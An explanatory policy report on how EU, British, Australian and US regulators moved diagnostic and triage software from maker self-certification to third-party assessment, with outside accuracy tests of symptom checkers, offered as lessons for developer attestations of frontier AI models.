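# When AI developers should not certify their own models: lessons from the reclassification of medical software

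## What does it mean for a maker to certify its own product?

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. In the European Union, a great many products, from toys and lifts to pacemakers and some software, must go through it before they reach the market. For many products, the maker carries out the whole assessment and then signs a declaration that the product complies, which is called self-certification. For others, the law requires an outside organisation to examine the maker's evidence, and that organisation can refuse a certificate.

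Regulators in the EU, Australia and the United Kingdom have decided that a maker's own declaration is no longer enough for most software that diagnoses patients or triages them (sorts them by how urgently they need care). The EU made this change through a classification provision known as Rule 11. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to revise the EU's device rules, and the EU has since been debating whether to reverse part of the change. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). A similar choice about whether to accept the maker's word has come up for the most capable AI models. Their developers often vouch for them in statements called developer attestations, which are the AI counterpart of self-certification.

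### Maker, buyer and third party

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms used in conformity assessment, and *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains them for NIST, the US standards institute. The first party is whoever provides the product. The second party has a user's interest in it, usually as the buyer. StandardsPortal gives the example of a manufacturer that inspects the critical components it buys. A third party is independent of both the provider and the users, though NIST notes in a presentation on software security that it has a financial interest in the assessment, even without a stake in the sale.

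Strictly speaking, "self-certification" is a misnomer, because in the standard's terms only a third party certifies. A maker issues a "supplier's declaration of conformity". The looser term is now common, and it does little harm as long as one distinguishes between producing evidence and attestation. Tests, inspections and audits produce evidence, and an attestation is the statement someone then makes based on that evidence. If a maker pays an independent laboratory for every test but signs the declaration itself, the product is still self-certified, because nobody outside the company decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

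### The maker's route

Medical devices are a convenient example because both routes appear in a single law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), better known as the Medical Device Regulation.

A product's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker states for it, determines whether it counts as a medical device and, if so, which risk class it belongs to. The maker is the first to judge both questions. In *Determining if a technology is a medical device* (2023), the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, tells developers that they are responsible for these judgments and warns that a wrong classification may lead to action against them.

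If the product is in the lowest class, the maker works out which of the Regulation's safety and performance requirements apply and designs the product to meet them. If the maker follows a harmonised standard (a technical standard whose reference the EU has published for this purpose), the product is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The maker must also run a risk management system and a quality management system, which consists of written procedures for designing, producing, monitoring and correcting its devices. It must also carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering clinical data to show that the device works and that its benefits justify its risks.

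All of this goes into a technical file, which must be complete enough for someone else to assess the device from it. The maker then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, and by doing so assumes legal responsibility for the device's compliance. It registers the device, affixes the CE mark (the letters a maker uses to declare to buyers and authorities that a product is compliant) and may start selling.

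For an ordinary device in this class, no outsider has to judge the file before sale. Importers and distributors must check that the mark and the declaration exist, but not whether the declaration is true.

Any outside scrutiny comes after the maker has certified the product. The maker must keep the file for at least ten years after it sells the last device, or fifteen for implants. It must record and report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall any device it has reason to believe is non-compliant. National authorities can demand the whole file, ask for free samples or access to the device, and restrict or recall a product if its maker fails to cooperate. These powers are considerable, but using them depends on an authority having a reason to investigate, or enough staff to check without one.

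### The third-party route

In the higher classes, the maker still does everything described above and signs the declaration, but a notified body must first be satisfied. A notified body is not a regulator but an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessment. The British equivalent is an approved body. As the European Commission (2012) explained in an earlier proposal to reform the rules, medical devices in Europe undergo conformity assessment and need no authorisation from a regulatory authority before sale.

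The maker chooses the notified body and pays it according to a fee list that the body must publish. To limit shopping around, the rules bar the maker from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and require it to disclose any earlier application that another body refused. The application contains a draft declaration of conformity, the documents describing the quality management system, the clinical evaluation plan and the arrangements for monitoring the device once it is on sale.

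The notified body then audits the quality system, partly on the maker's premises. At least one member of the audit team must have experience assessing the technology concerned. Alongside the audit, the body examines technical files. For devices in the middle classes, it examines only a sample, chosen based on factors such as how new the technology is and what earlier assessments found. It reviews the clinical evidence in each sampled file and checks whether the maker's conclusions follow. A company with several similar products can therefore hold a valid certificate before the body has reviewed all their files. For devices in the highest class, the body examines every file and must also carry out tests or ask the maker to do so.

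If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for at most five years, and the body's identification number appears next to the CE mark. The body can attach conditions, such as restricting the intended purpose to certain groups of patients. The maker must tell the body before making any substantial change to the quality system or the range of devices, and the body decides whether the change needs a further audit.

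After certification, the notified body returns for surveillance at least once every twelve months. At least once every five years it also visits unannounced and tests samples from the maker's production or from the market. As a rule, no lead auditor may handle the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The notified body also reviews more product files during this period. RISE MNB, a Swedish notified body, writes in *Surveillance and post-certification monitoring activities* that it chooses these files based on the product category, the class and which products it has yet to assess. If a sampled device does not match its file, a notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

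The procedure is still changing. In May 2026 the Commission issued an implementing regulation to make conformity assessment more predictable and consistent. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, welcomed the regulation in its *MedTech Monthly* (2026).

### The four risk classes

The route depends on the risk class. The European Commission's examples below come from the directives that preceded the current Regulation. The right-hand column gives the main procedure under the Regulation, which also allows some alternatives based on testing the product itself.

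| Class | Risk | Examples | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Sticking plasters, corrective glasses | None, except on sterility, measuring functions and the reuse of surgical instruments |
| IIa | Low to medium | Tracheal tubes, dental fillings | Audit of the quality system; at least one technical file per category of device |
| IIb | Medium to high | X-ray machines, bone plates and screws | The same audit; at least one file per generic device group, and every file for most implants |
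| III | High | Heart valves, hip replacements, breast implants | The same audit; every file |

The general safety and performance requirements apply in all four classes, as do the duties to manage risk, evaluate clinical evidence, keep a technical file and report serious incidents, so the table is not a scale of how safe a product has to be. A class I maker that skips its clinical evaluation breaks the law just as a class III maker would. When regulators move a type of product from class I to class IIa, which is one case of upclassification, they keep the safety requirements the same and require someone else to check the maker's work.

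This is less true for the higher classes. Makers of class III devices and implants must, with some exceptions, run clinical investigations, which are studies of the device in human subjects. The European Union also requires every maker's quality system to be proportionate to the class of the device. So the amount of evidence rises with the class as well. But at the boundary between classes I and IIa, which is the one that matters for most diagnostic software, the main difference is who checks the device.

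In classes IIa and above, a notified body can dispute the maker's choice of class, and a national authority then settles the matter. A maker that puts its product in class I has no notified body to dispute that choice, so wrongly choosing class I removes the check most likely to catch the error.

### How legislators choose between the routes

*Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) is the EU's template for laws on all kinds of products. It lists standard certification procedures, called modules, from the least to the most stringent, and legislators drafting a new product law are supposed to choose among them. They should consider whether a module suits the type of product and the type and degree of risk, and avoid modules that would be too burdensome for the risks. Where they require a third party, they should consider the maker's need for a choice between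 having its quality system approved and having the product certified. The Decision does not legally bind later legislators. The EU institutions described it as a political commitment and named medical devices among the fields that might need their own adaptations.

The Decision also gives the standard argument for leaving assessment with the maker, who knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore "best placed" to carry out the whole procedure. In context, this is mainly meant to keep the duty from passing to importers and distributors, but it also applies to outside assessors, who will nearly always know less about a product than the people who built it. However, the maker also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. Carnahan and Phelps say that third-party certification may give more confidence because the certifier has to be impartial and free of commercial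 and financial pressure. Much of the dispute over self-certification is about whether the maker's knowledge or its interest in the result matters more for a given product.

NIST's criteria are more concrete. Carnahan and Phelps write that a supplier's declaration is generally used when the consequences of non-conformity are low, when suitable penalties exist for selling non-conforming products, "and/or" when there are suitable ways of getting such products off the market. The "and/or" could mean that a product must meet all three conditions before its maker may vouch for it, or that one is enough, in which case a dangerous product could qualify because recalls work well.

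In a companion guide, *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) ask agencies to find the "confidence point," at which the risk of non-conformity balances the cost of demonstrating conformity. They acknowledge that agencies can only estimate this point. Risk here means how severe the consequences would be and how often they would probably occur. To judge the likelihood, an agency can look at whether the industry has a documented record of meeting the requirements or failing to, and whether liability and legal penalties deter violations. It should also consider how likely recalls are, how well the recall system works, and whether there is a science-based method for determining conformity. The last question matters because, without a sound method, an outside assessor can offer little more than a second opinion.

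Authorities can recall a product only after somebody notices the fault, so the criterion about removing products depends partly on whether faults can be detected. If a plaster does not stick, the user will notice within the hour. If a program wrongly classifies a symptom as harmless, there may be nothing to connect the error to an illness found months later, and the user and the doctor may never report it. The harder faults are to detect after sale, the less useful authorities' powers over self-certified products are, and the stronger the case for checking products beforehand.

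The criteria lead to different results in two American examples. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products, in addition to penalties, market surveillance and a recall system. By contrast, after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers used a government contractor's software to reach federal agencies, NIST advised federal buyers in February 2022 to accept software producers' own attestations of secure development unless a risk-based approach called for a second or third party. This advice was partly a response to concerns about cost and intellectual property, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022).

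### General-purpose and frontier models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws need a firmer definition, so legislators often set a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. The EU's AI Act has a related category, general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) lists the extra duties of their developers, who must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's conformity assessment applies only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device's intended purpose determines its class,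 the evidence it needs and its route to market, but a general-purpose model can give medical advice in one conversation and write software in the next without its developer having stated either purpose.

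## How and why was diagnostic and triage software moved out of self-certification?

Under the EU's previous law, Directive 93/42/EEC, makers could certify most medical software themselves. The directive had the same four risk classes as the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced it in May 2021, but legislators had written its classification rules with physical equipment in mind. Stand-alone software (software that is not part of another device) met the criteria of few of these rules, so it fell into class I by default. The law firm Sidley (2019) wrote that most stand-alone software was then still in class I, and that the move into higher classes would be the Regulation's biggest change for software.

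### The old directive

An amendment of 2007 had made clear that a program could be a medical device in its own right if its maker specifically intended it for a medical purpose. The directive treated all such programs as "active" devices, a category that otherwise consists of equipment running on electricity or another outside source of energy. The European Commission's *Qualification and Classification of stand alone software* (2016), a non-binding guide, lists the four classification rules that could apply to them:

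- Rule 9 covered devices that treat patients by exchanging energy with the body, along with anything that controls those devices. Radiotherapy planning software was in class IIb under this rule.
- Rule 10 covered certain diagnostic devices, including those that "allow direct diagnosis".
- Rule 11 covered devices that put medicines or other substances into the body or take them out. It has nothing to do with the Rule 11 in today's Regulation.
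- Rule 12 put all other active devices in class I.

Under the directive's annex of *Classification Criteria*, software that drove another device or influenced its use also took that device's class.

Most of these routes to a higher class depended on a physical effect or a connection to other equipment. A program that took a list of symptoms and gave advice had neither, so only Rule 10 could move it out of class I. That rule put a device in class IIa if its maker intended it "to allow direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes", or in class IIb if it was intended to monitor vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. The Commission gave the example of programs that display a patient's heart rate, which were in class IIa for routine check-ups and class IIb for intensive care.

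According to the MHRA's *Symptom checkers*, a one-page appendix to the British regulator's software guidance, a device allows direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself or provides decisive information for making one. A device also qualifies if its maker claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. The MHRA adds that an "indicative diagnosis" may be enough if lay people will use the device.

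This test left makers ways to keep their software in class I. The words "of vital physiological processes" might limit only monitoring, or diagnosis as well. If they limited both, a questionnaire about headaches would fall outside Rule 10 whatever it concluded. Even if they limited only monitoring, a maker could describe the output as information to discuss with a doctor and argue that it was therefore not decisive, and no notified body would be involved to dispute this.

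The directive's rules gave more weight to whether software was connected to a machine than to what would happen if the software was wrong, so the results could look odd. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy that advises device makers, considers several products to have been in class I under the directive, including software that suggests diagnoses based on test results, an app for diagnosing sleep apnoea, and an app that helps doctors choose cancer drugs and calculate the dose. An overdose of cancer drugs or insulin can kill, yet the Commission's guide put insulin dose planning software in class IIb, presumably because it influences how an insulin pump works.

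### Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Regulation has three parts, which remain in force while legislators consider the Commission's proposal of December 2025. The first covers software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". Such software is in class IIa by default, in class IIb if the decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.

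Under the second part of the rule, software for monitoring physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. Under the third part, all other software is in class I.

How much software stays in class I depends on how broadly one reads the first limb. The most influential reading comes from *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11), published in 2019 by the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of member state representatives and is chaired by the Commission. In the group's view, medical software by its nature provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the first limb applies in general to all software with a medical purpose. This reading leaves very little in class I.

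The group treats the second part as a special rule for software that only monitors. It is meant to keep a program in the same class as a physical monitor that does the same job. However, it covers any physiological process, while the corresponding rule for equipment covers only vital ones. If several rules apply to one product, the strictest one applies. In one of the group's examples, a program controls a laser scanner and analyses its images for melanoma. The scanner alone is in class IIa, but the software is in class III because it is used to diagnose cancer.

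The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revision of the guidance on 17 June 2025. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, describes the revision as a set of clarifications on intended purpose, Rule 11 and software made up of several modules. In a draft of the revision, the Medical Device Coordination Group spelled out that the first limb also covers software for estimating someone's risk of developing a disease. Under new text in the draft, makers whose medical software runs inside a larger product that is not a medical device must mark where the medical part begins and ends and assess any feature of the host product, such as its user interface, that could affect safety.

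The same draft gives two examples of software that remains in class I: an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating, and an app that predicts a woman's fertile days to help her conceive. Software for contraception is in class IIb under a separate rule. Two apps could therefore make the same calculation from the same temperature readings, but only the contraceptive one would need a notified body, because their makers state different purposes.

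### The international grid

According to the coordination group, Rule 11 was meant to mirror the work of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. In 2014, the forum published a framework that sorts medical software by risk, based on both how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in decisions about their care.

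A condition is critical if prompt and accurate action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. The forum also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without professional support. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives clinical management" if its output guides the next step, for instance by helping with a diagnosis or triaging patients. It "informs clinical management" if its output only adds to the information available for weighing the options.

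The forum's categories run from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest). The coordination group's guidance matches them to EU classes, shown here in brackets. The two systems use different numbering, so the forum's category III corresponds to the EU's class IIb.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Category IV (class III) | Category III (class IIb) | Category II (class IIa) |
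| Serious | Category III (class IIb) | Category II (class IIa) | Category I (class IIa) |
| Non-serious | Category II (class IIa) | Category I (class IIa) | Category I (class IIa) |

Despite its origins, Rule 11 does not follow the grid closely. Its wording bases the class on how much harm a decision could do, regardless of whether the software made the diagnosis or was one source among many. The coordination group's own examples depart from that wording. The group puts a program that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of some cancers, in class IIa because it merely informs the doctor. The Johner Institute objects that the wrong chemotherapy could surely cause a serious deterioration, which would mean at least class IIb. The group puts an app that analyses a user's heartbeat and alerts a physician to abnormalities in class IIb, but the institute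 points out that there is always some probability of death, so the text of the rule would lead to class III.

COCIR (2017), a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT, made the more general criticism that Rule 11 considers the severity of harm but not its probability. Risk normally combines the two, so the association warned that a product's class might not correlate well with its risk. The criticism describes the rule's text fairly. The grid also lacks an estimate of how often the software is wrong, but it includes a rough proxy for the chance that an error reaches the patient, since a doctor with several other sources of information is more likely to notice a mistake.

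The coordination group's guidance also narrows the gap by taking probability into account. The 2019 version, published by the European Commission, applies a higher class if decisions based on incorrect information are "reasonably likely" to have an impact that may cause the harm in question. The rule itself does not contain the words "reasonably likely". The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rule means. The group also describes its table as illustrative. Software may therefore fall into one class under the law and a lower one under the official guidance.

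The EU's version of the grid also has no class I, because it puts the forum's two lowest categories in class IIa. The grid can help determine how closely a notified body examines a product, but the EU does not use it to decide whether the product needs one.

### An app for chest pain

Suppose a phone app asks users about their symptoms and tells someone with chest pain either to wait or to go to hospital. It takes no measurements, and no doctor sees its advice before the user does. Its most dangerous mistake would be to tell someone who is having a heart attack to wait.

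The app needs classifying only if it is a medical device. In the EU it probably is, under both the old and new rules, because it evaluates one person's data to influence that person's care. The European Commission wrote in 2016 that the risk from a malfunction was not in itself a criterion for deciding whether software was a device, and the coordination group takes the same view today.

Under the old directive, the app's class depended only on whether it allowed direct diagnosis, because it exchanged no energy with the body and delivered no medicine. If it said "go to hospital" without naming a disease, its maker could put it in class I. If it also told the user that a heart attack was likely, it might count as allowing direct diagnosis, which would put it in class IIa. Even though heart attacks can be fatal, the app could go no higher under the diagnosis rule, because class IIb was for monitoring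 vital signs and a questionnaire does not monitor them.

People with chest pain may use an app to decide whether to seek treatment, and a wrong decision to wait may cause death. Read literally, Rule 11 therefore puts the app in class III, the same class as heart valves. The maker could cite the guidance to argue that death is not a reasonably likely result of wrong advice, because most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack. A notified body could reply that the app is meant to identify the minority who are.

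The grid instead puts the app in category III, because a possible heart attack is a critical condition and the forum counts triage as driving clinical management. The coordination group matches category III to class IIb. If the app gave users a diagnosis to act on at once, it would be in category IV, which corresponds to class III.

Britain has kept the old directive's classes. Stand-alone software there is in class I, IIa or IIb, depending on its intended purpose, according to the law firm CMS's briefing *MHRA releases updated guidance on medical device software and apps*. The MHRA last updated its software guidance in July 2023, according to the page for its *Medical devices* (2014). Under the appendix on symptom checkers, software that only directs the user to suitable care is unlikely to be a device. The MHRA's two examples are advice to see a GP and advice to go to A&E, so it is not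 entirely clear whether advice to stay at home would count. An app that also listed the conditions matching the user's symptoms, or indicated how likely each one was, might be a device. It would then be in class I, or class IIa if it allowed direct diagnosis.

| Rules | The app only says to wait or go to hospital | The app also says that a heart attack is likely |
|---|---|---|
| Old EU directive | Class I | Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis, otherwise class I |
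| Rule 11, read literally | Class III | Class III |
| IMDRF grid, with EU classes | Category III (class IIb) | Category III or IV (class IIb or III) |
| Current British guidance | Probably not a device | Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis, otherwise class I |

The British result is awkward because adding a list of possible conditions would bring the app under the device rules, although the advice to wait is the part that could kill the user. The list might even prompt someone to ignore that advice. A maker that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to tell its users less.

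### How the rule entered the EU text

The Commission proposed the Regulation in 2012 in reaction to the scandal over breast implants and problems with some metal hip replacements, according to the law firm Noerr's *On-going negotiations on the Medical Devices Regulation*. The proposal had no special rule for classifying software. Stand-alone software that was independent of other devices was to be "classified in its own right", meaning under the general rules for active devices.

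Experts from the member states noticed the problem early on. A draft that the Council of the European Union circulated in October 2014 has a footnote about a possible new rule, which the experts had worded at an earlier meeting. Devices that define how a patient should be treated would be in class IIa, or in class IIb if a wrong result could lead to a decision that endangered the patient's life. Rule 11 later followed the same reasoning, that the harm comes from a decision based on wrong information. But the experts' version stopped at class IIb, and according to the footnote, some of them did not believe there was enough evidence for class III.

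Other footnotes in the draft show that negotiators did sometimes ask for evidence. German and British delegates questioned the basis for France's proposal to put radiation therapy devices in class III. The draft also defined "direct diagnosis" much as the MHRA does, and experts felt that the definition needed an impact assessment, particularly for software.

The software rule arrived late, during negotiations between the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament, neither of which had included it in its opening position. A Council table of compromises from May 2016 lists it as a new "Rule 10a", proposed by the member state holding the Council's presidency. The Parliament's negotiators tentatively accepted it on 29 March, and the two sides agreed on it on 13 May. Alicia Payne and a co-author, writing for lawyers and companies that year, said the draft had been revised "at the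 last minute" to include the rule.

The text was nearly the same as today's Rule 11. It covered decisions that could "directly or indirectly" cause harm, a phrase legislators later dropped, and it went up to class III. The only reason the table gives for the new rule is "to avoid misclassification of independent software". It refers to a working paper for details but cites no incidents, recalls or studies of software performance.

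The coordination group gave fuller reasons in 2019, after the law had passed. First, the old rules had a gap. They mainly dealt with the transfer of energy and substances, whereas software usually does harm indirectly, by failing to provide correct information. Second, the group wanted to align with the IMDRF. This was already an aim of the negotiations in 2015, when a draft recital by the Council of the European Union for the companion regulation on laboratory tests called for taking the forum's guidance into account, including on classification, to promote safety and make trade easier.

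The EU cited very little evidence about software in particular. The argument that the old rules left a gap does not depend on such evidence, because a wrong dose can clearly kill, and rules about energy and substances will not catch a wrong dose on a screen. The old classes therefore did not track the possible harm. But this argument does not establish how often class I software gave wrong information, or whether notified bodies would have caught the errors. There may have been little evidence to cite, because errors in self-certified software are hard to detect, but the legislators did not say so.

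### Australia

Australia had much the same problem as the EU. Its rules did not account for the harm that wrong information could do, and most medical software was in the lowest class. The country's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), consulted on reclassifying software in early 2019. The government adopted new rules that December, and they took effect on 25 February 2021. Makers of software already on the market had until November 2024 to complete the move to a new class.

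Unlike Rule 11, the Australian rules classify software partly by who receives the information. Software that diagnoses or screens for a disease that could kill someone without urgent treatment is in class III, the highest class. An app that screened the public for heart attacks would be in this class. If software only gives a health professional information for diagnosing the same disease, it is in class IIb. For serious diseases that are less urgent, the corresponding classes are IIb and IIa, and for everything else they are IIa and I. Manufacturers can therefore still self-certify software that helps professionals diagnose minor conditions. The reform moved some products into higher classes, but it also excluded some kinds of low-risk health software from device regulation altogether.

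The TGA's reasons resembled the EU's. It wanted to close the gap in the old rules, match scrutiny to the possible harm, and come closer to international practice. It went further than the EU on evidence, publishing a rapid review in 2020 of the literature on actual and potential harm from medical software. The government had already adopted the new rules by then, though they had not yet taken effect, so the review could support the decision but could not have prompted it.

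### The British plan

In 2021, the MHRA proposed to adopt the IMDRF's categories almost unchanged. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2022) contains the proposals and the government's response. Of 189 respondents, 82% supported the change, 10% opposed it and 8% did not know or had no opinion. Supporters mainly wanted international alignment and saw the framework as logical, clear and proportionate. Many respondents asked for clearer definitions of the terms that determine a product's category, such as "diagnose/treat" and "informing clinical management". The government decided to adopt the categories for all medical software except software for laboratory tests, which it excluded to avoid diverging from the EU's separate rules for those products.

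The British plan uses the same grid as the EU's guidance but treats the lowest category differently. The MHRA proposed to renumber the forum's categories I, II, III and IV as classes I, IIa, IIb and III, which would leave the lowest category in class I, whereas the EU's guidance puts it in class IIa. A program that only informs a doctor about a serious condition would therefore need a notified body in the EU, but no approved body in Britain. The chest-pain app would be in class IIb in both the EU and Britain, provided that it counted as a device in Britain.

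The MHRA also suggested an "airlock classification rule", which neither the EU nor Australia had tried. If the risks of new software were unclear, the regulator could put it in a temporary class and monitor and restrict it like a high-risk device. Patients could use the product early, and the regulator could assign a permanent class once it understood the risks better. Under an ordinary classification rule, by contrast, someone has to know roughly what could go wrong before choosing a class.

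Support for the airlock was weaker. Of 163 respondents, 60% were in favour, 14% were against and 26% did not know or had no opinion. Supporters most often said it would help innovation and access, so many of them may have seen it as a faster way to market rather than an extra safeguard. Some respondents warned that burdensome requirements could instead raise costs and slow innovation. Opponents argued that makers should understand and control a product's risks before selling it, and that an airlock might be unnecessary if the IMDRF rules were clear enough. They also pointed out that devices already reach the market faster than medicines. The government remained interested but put off a decision until a further consultation, because many supporters had said they needed more detail.

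The MHRA gave much the same reasons as the other regulators. It wanted scrutiny to be "more commensurate" with risk, and it said that Great Britain was out of line with other major regulators. It also noted that the existing regulations had few provisions aimed at software, and it hoped that alignment would make the UK a more attractive place to develop and make devices. The software chapter of the consultation cites no incidents, recalls or accuracy studies. The MHRA asked respondents for "any available relevant evidence" on the chapter's other proposals, including the airlock, but on the IMDRF rule it asked only for their reasons and the impact they expected. The 82% therefore shows that the people who chose to respond, many of them on behalf of organisations, liked the idea, but it is little evidence of whether class I software was harming patients.

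Another MHRA proposal, to require medical software to include a link for reporting adverse incidents, might have produced such evidence. Supporters said that this would encourage more people to report problems and make it easier to investigate possible faults. Of 178 respondents, 51% were in favour and 31% were against, which was much weaker support than the new classification received. Opponents objected that some software has no suitable user interface, and that a link specific to one country would complicate development.

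Britain had still not changed its classes when a new draft appeared in May 2026.

### The American contrast

The United States has moved in the opposite direction for some of the same software. When a device needs outside review before sale, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for it, not a private body chosen by the maker. But in 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients, from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information and offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions, for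 instance by tolerating software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The Johner Institute contrasts the EU's approach with the FDA's, saying that the FDA "deliberately deregulates digital products". The chest-pain app would not qualify for the exclusion, because its users are patients. However, in its 2022 policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device rules for apps that use a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise users when to see a doctor.

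## How did self-certified health software perform when outsiders tested it?

Regulators moved diagnostic software into higher classes because their rules had gaps, and they cited almost no tests of the software itself, though some existed. The best-known tests are of symptom checkers, which take a lay user's symptoms and suggest possible conditions, how urgently to seek care, or both. Researchers have also reviewed the evidence behind skin cancer apps and radiology software.

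### Symptom checkers and invented patients

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) published the first large test of symptom checkers, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, in the BMJ. They entered 45 vignettes, which are short written descriptions of fictitious patients, into 23 free checkers. A third of the patients needed emergency care, a third needed a doctor less urgently, and a third could look after themselves. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and somewhere in the first 20 suggestions 58% of the time. Their advice on how urgently to seek care was right 57% of the time.

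Most of the symptom checkers' triage errors were overcautious. Rapaport reports in *Online symptom-checkers are often wrong* that when patients could safely have stayed at home, they were told so only 33% of the time.

The symptom checkers were about as accurate as the telephone triage lines that doctors' practices commonly use, and better than a general internet search, according to Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015). But in a follow-up by the same researchers, doctors put the correct diagnosis first for 72% of the vignettes, more than twice the checkers' rate.

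*The quality of diagnosis and triage advice* (Hill, Sim and Mills, 2020) reported similar results in Australia from 36 symptom checkers and 48 vignettes. The correct diagnosis came first in 36% of tests, according to InSight+'s *Online symptom checkers still a long way to go*. Individual checkers ranged from 12% to 61%. Triage advice was right in 338 of 688 tests (49%), and more often for emergencies (63%) than for patients who could look after themselves (40%).

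Later literature reviews also found low accuracy, but they are not independent confirmation, because they include many of the same studies. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* covers ten studies, including the one by Semigran and colleagues. In those studies, checkers put the correct diagnosis first between 19% and about 38% of the time, according to *Study*, Olsen's news report on the review. An earlier review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, found one clear exception. At a student health centre, a checker's classifications agreed well with the clinicians' diagnoses, but only 59 students took part.

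### Has accuracy improved?

In 2020, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues repeated the BMJ test on 22 checkers that gave triage advice, using the same 45 vignettes (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, 2022). They also compared the checkers with lay people who had judged the same cases unaided. The table gives the median results. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies recognised as emergencies, and specificity is the share of other cases recognised as non-emergencies.

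| | Checkers, 2015 | Checkers, 2020 | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 35.5% | 45.5% | – |
| Correct choice among three levels of urgency | 59.1% | 55.8% | – |
| Sensitivity to emergencies | 85.7% | 51.9% | 73.3% |
| Specificity | 82.1% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

Diagnosis had improved somewhat, although the vignettes had been public for five years and developers could have trained their software on them. Triage had not improved overall. The newer checkers sent fewer people to hospital unnecessarily but missed many more emergencies.

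If one in 50 users had an emergency, a checker with the median scores from 2015 would recognise 17 of the 20 emergencies among 1,000 users and send about 175 of the other users to emergency care. A checker with the 2020 scores would send only about 66 of the others, but it would recognise just 10 emergencies. The lay people would recognise about 15 and send 98 of the others.

Over-cautious advice also does harm, because it fills emergency departments, worries people who are well, and may teach users to ignore it. In the 2015 data, a symptom checker called iTriage recommended emergency care every time, so it could not miss an emergency but was useless for triage. An assessor therefore cannot judge a checker by its missed emergencies alone. Somebody has to decide how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable for each emergency caught, and under self-certification that person is the product's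 maker.

The comparison over time has weaknesses. Only eight of the 15 triage checkers from 2015 were still available in 2020, and five of those eight had improved, so the change in the medians partly reflects different products entering the sample. Also, one research assistant entered all the cases in 2020. Still, Schmieding and colleagues found the same low sensitivity to emergencies, a median of 61.5%, when they reanalysed the Australian data. The Australian study had called the checkers' advice generally risk-averse. Both descriptions can be true, because a checker can send people with colds to the doctor and still miss a heart attack.

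Only four of the 22 checkers beat the median lay person on every measure of judging whether a case was an emergency. Five did so for judging whether the patient needed professional care at all, and none did both. Even when the 2020 checkers put the correct diagnosis first, they gave the wrong level of urgency 38% of the time. This is a problem for the British rules, which are stricter about naming conditions than about triage advice.

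### Real heart attacks

Vignette tests may overestimate how well symptom checkers work for the people who use them, as Schmieding and colleagues acknowledge. In these tests, a researcher enters the relevant facts from an orderly description, whereas patients leave things out, choose the wrong words and may have several illnesses at once.

Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, came closer to real use by entering symptoms from the records of 100 consecutive heart attack patients at a specialist heart centre into eight checkers, seven of which gave triage advice. This is also one of the few studies to report the products' legal status. Five were registered with the MHRA in class I, so their makers had certified them. The researchers could not establish the status of the others.

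On average, the checkers named a heart attack as the most likely cause in 48% of cases, with a range from 6% to 85%. They did better at triage, recommending urgent treatment in 83% of cases. That figure fell to 53% for the 16 patients with atypical symptoms. It was 34% for the women in that group, but this number is very uncertain because there were only five of them.

These results are directly relevant to the chest-pain app discussed earlier, but every patient in the study had a heart attack, so a checker that sent all its users to hospital would have scored 100%. The study cannot show how many healthy people the better checkers would have alarmed. The patients had also all reached a hospital, and doctors had already recorded their symptoms.

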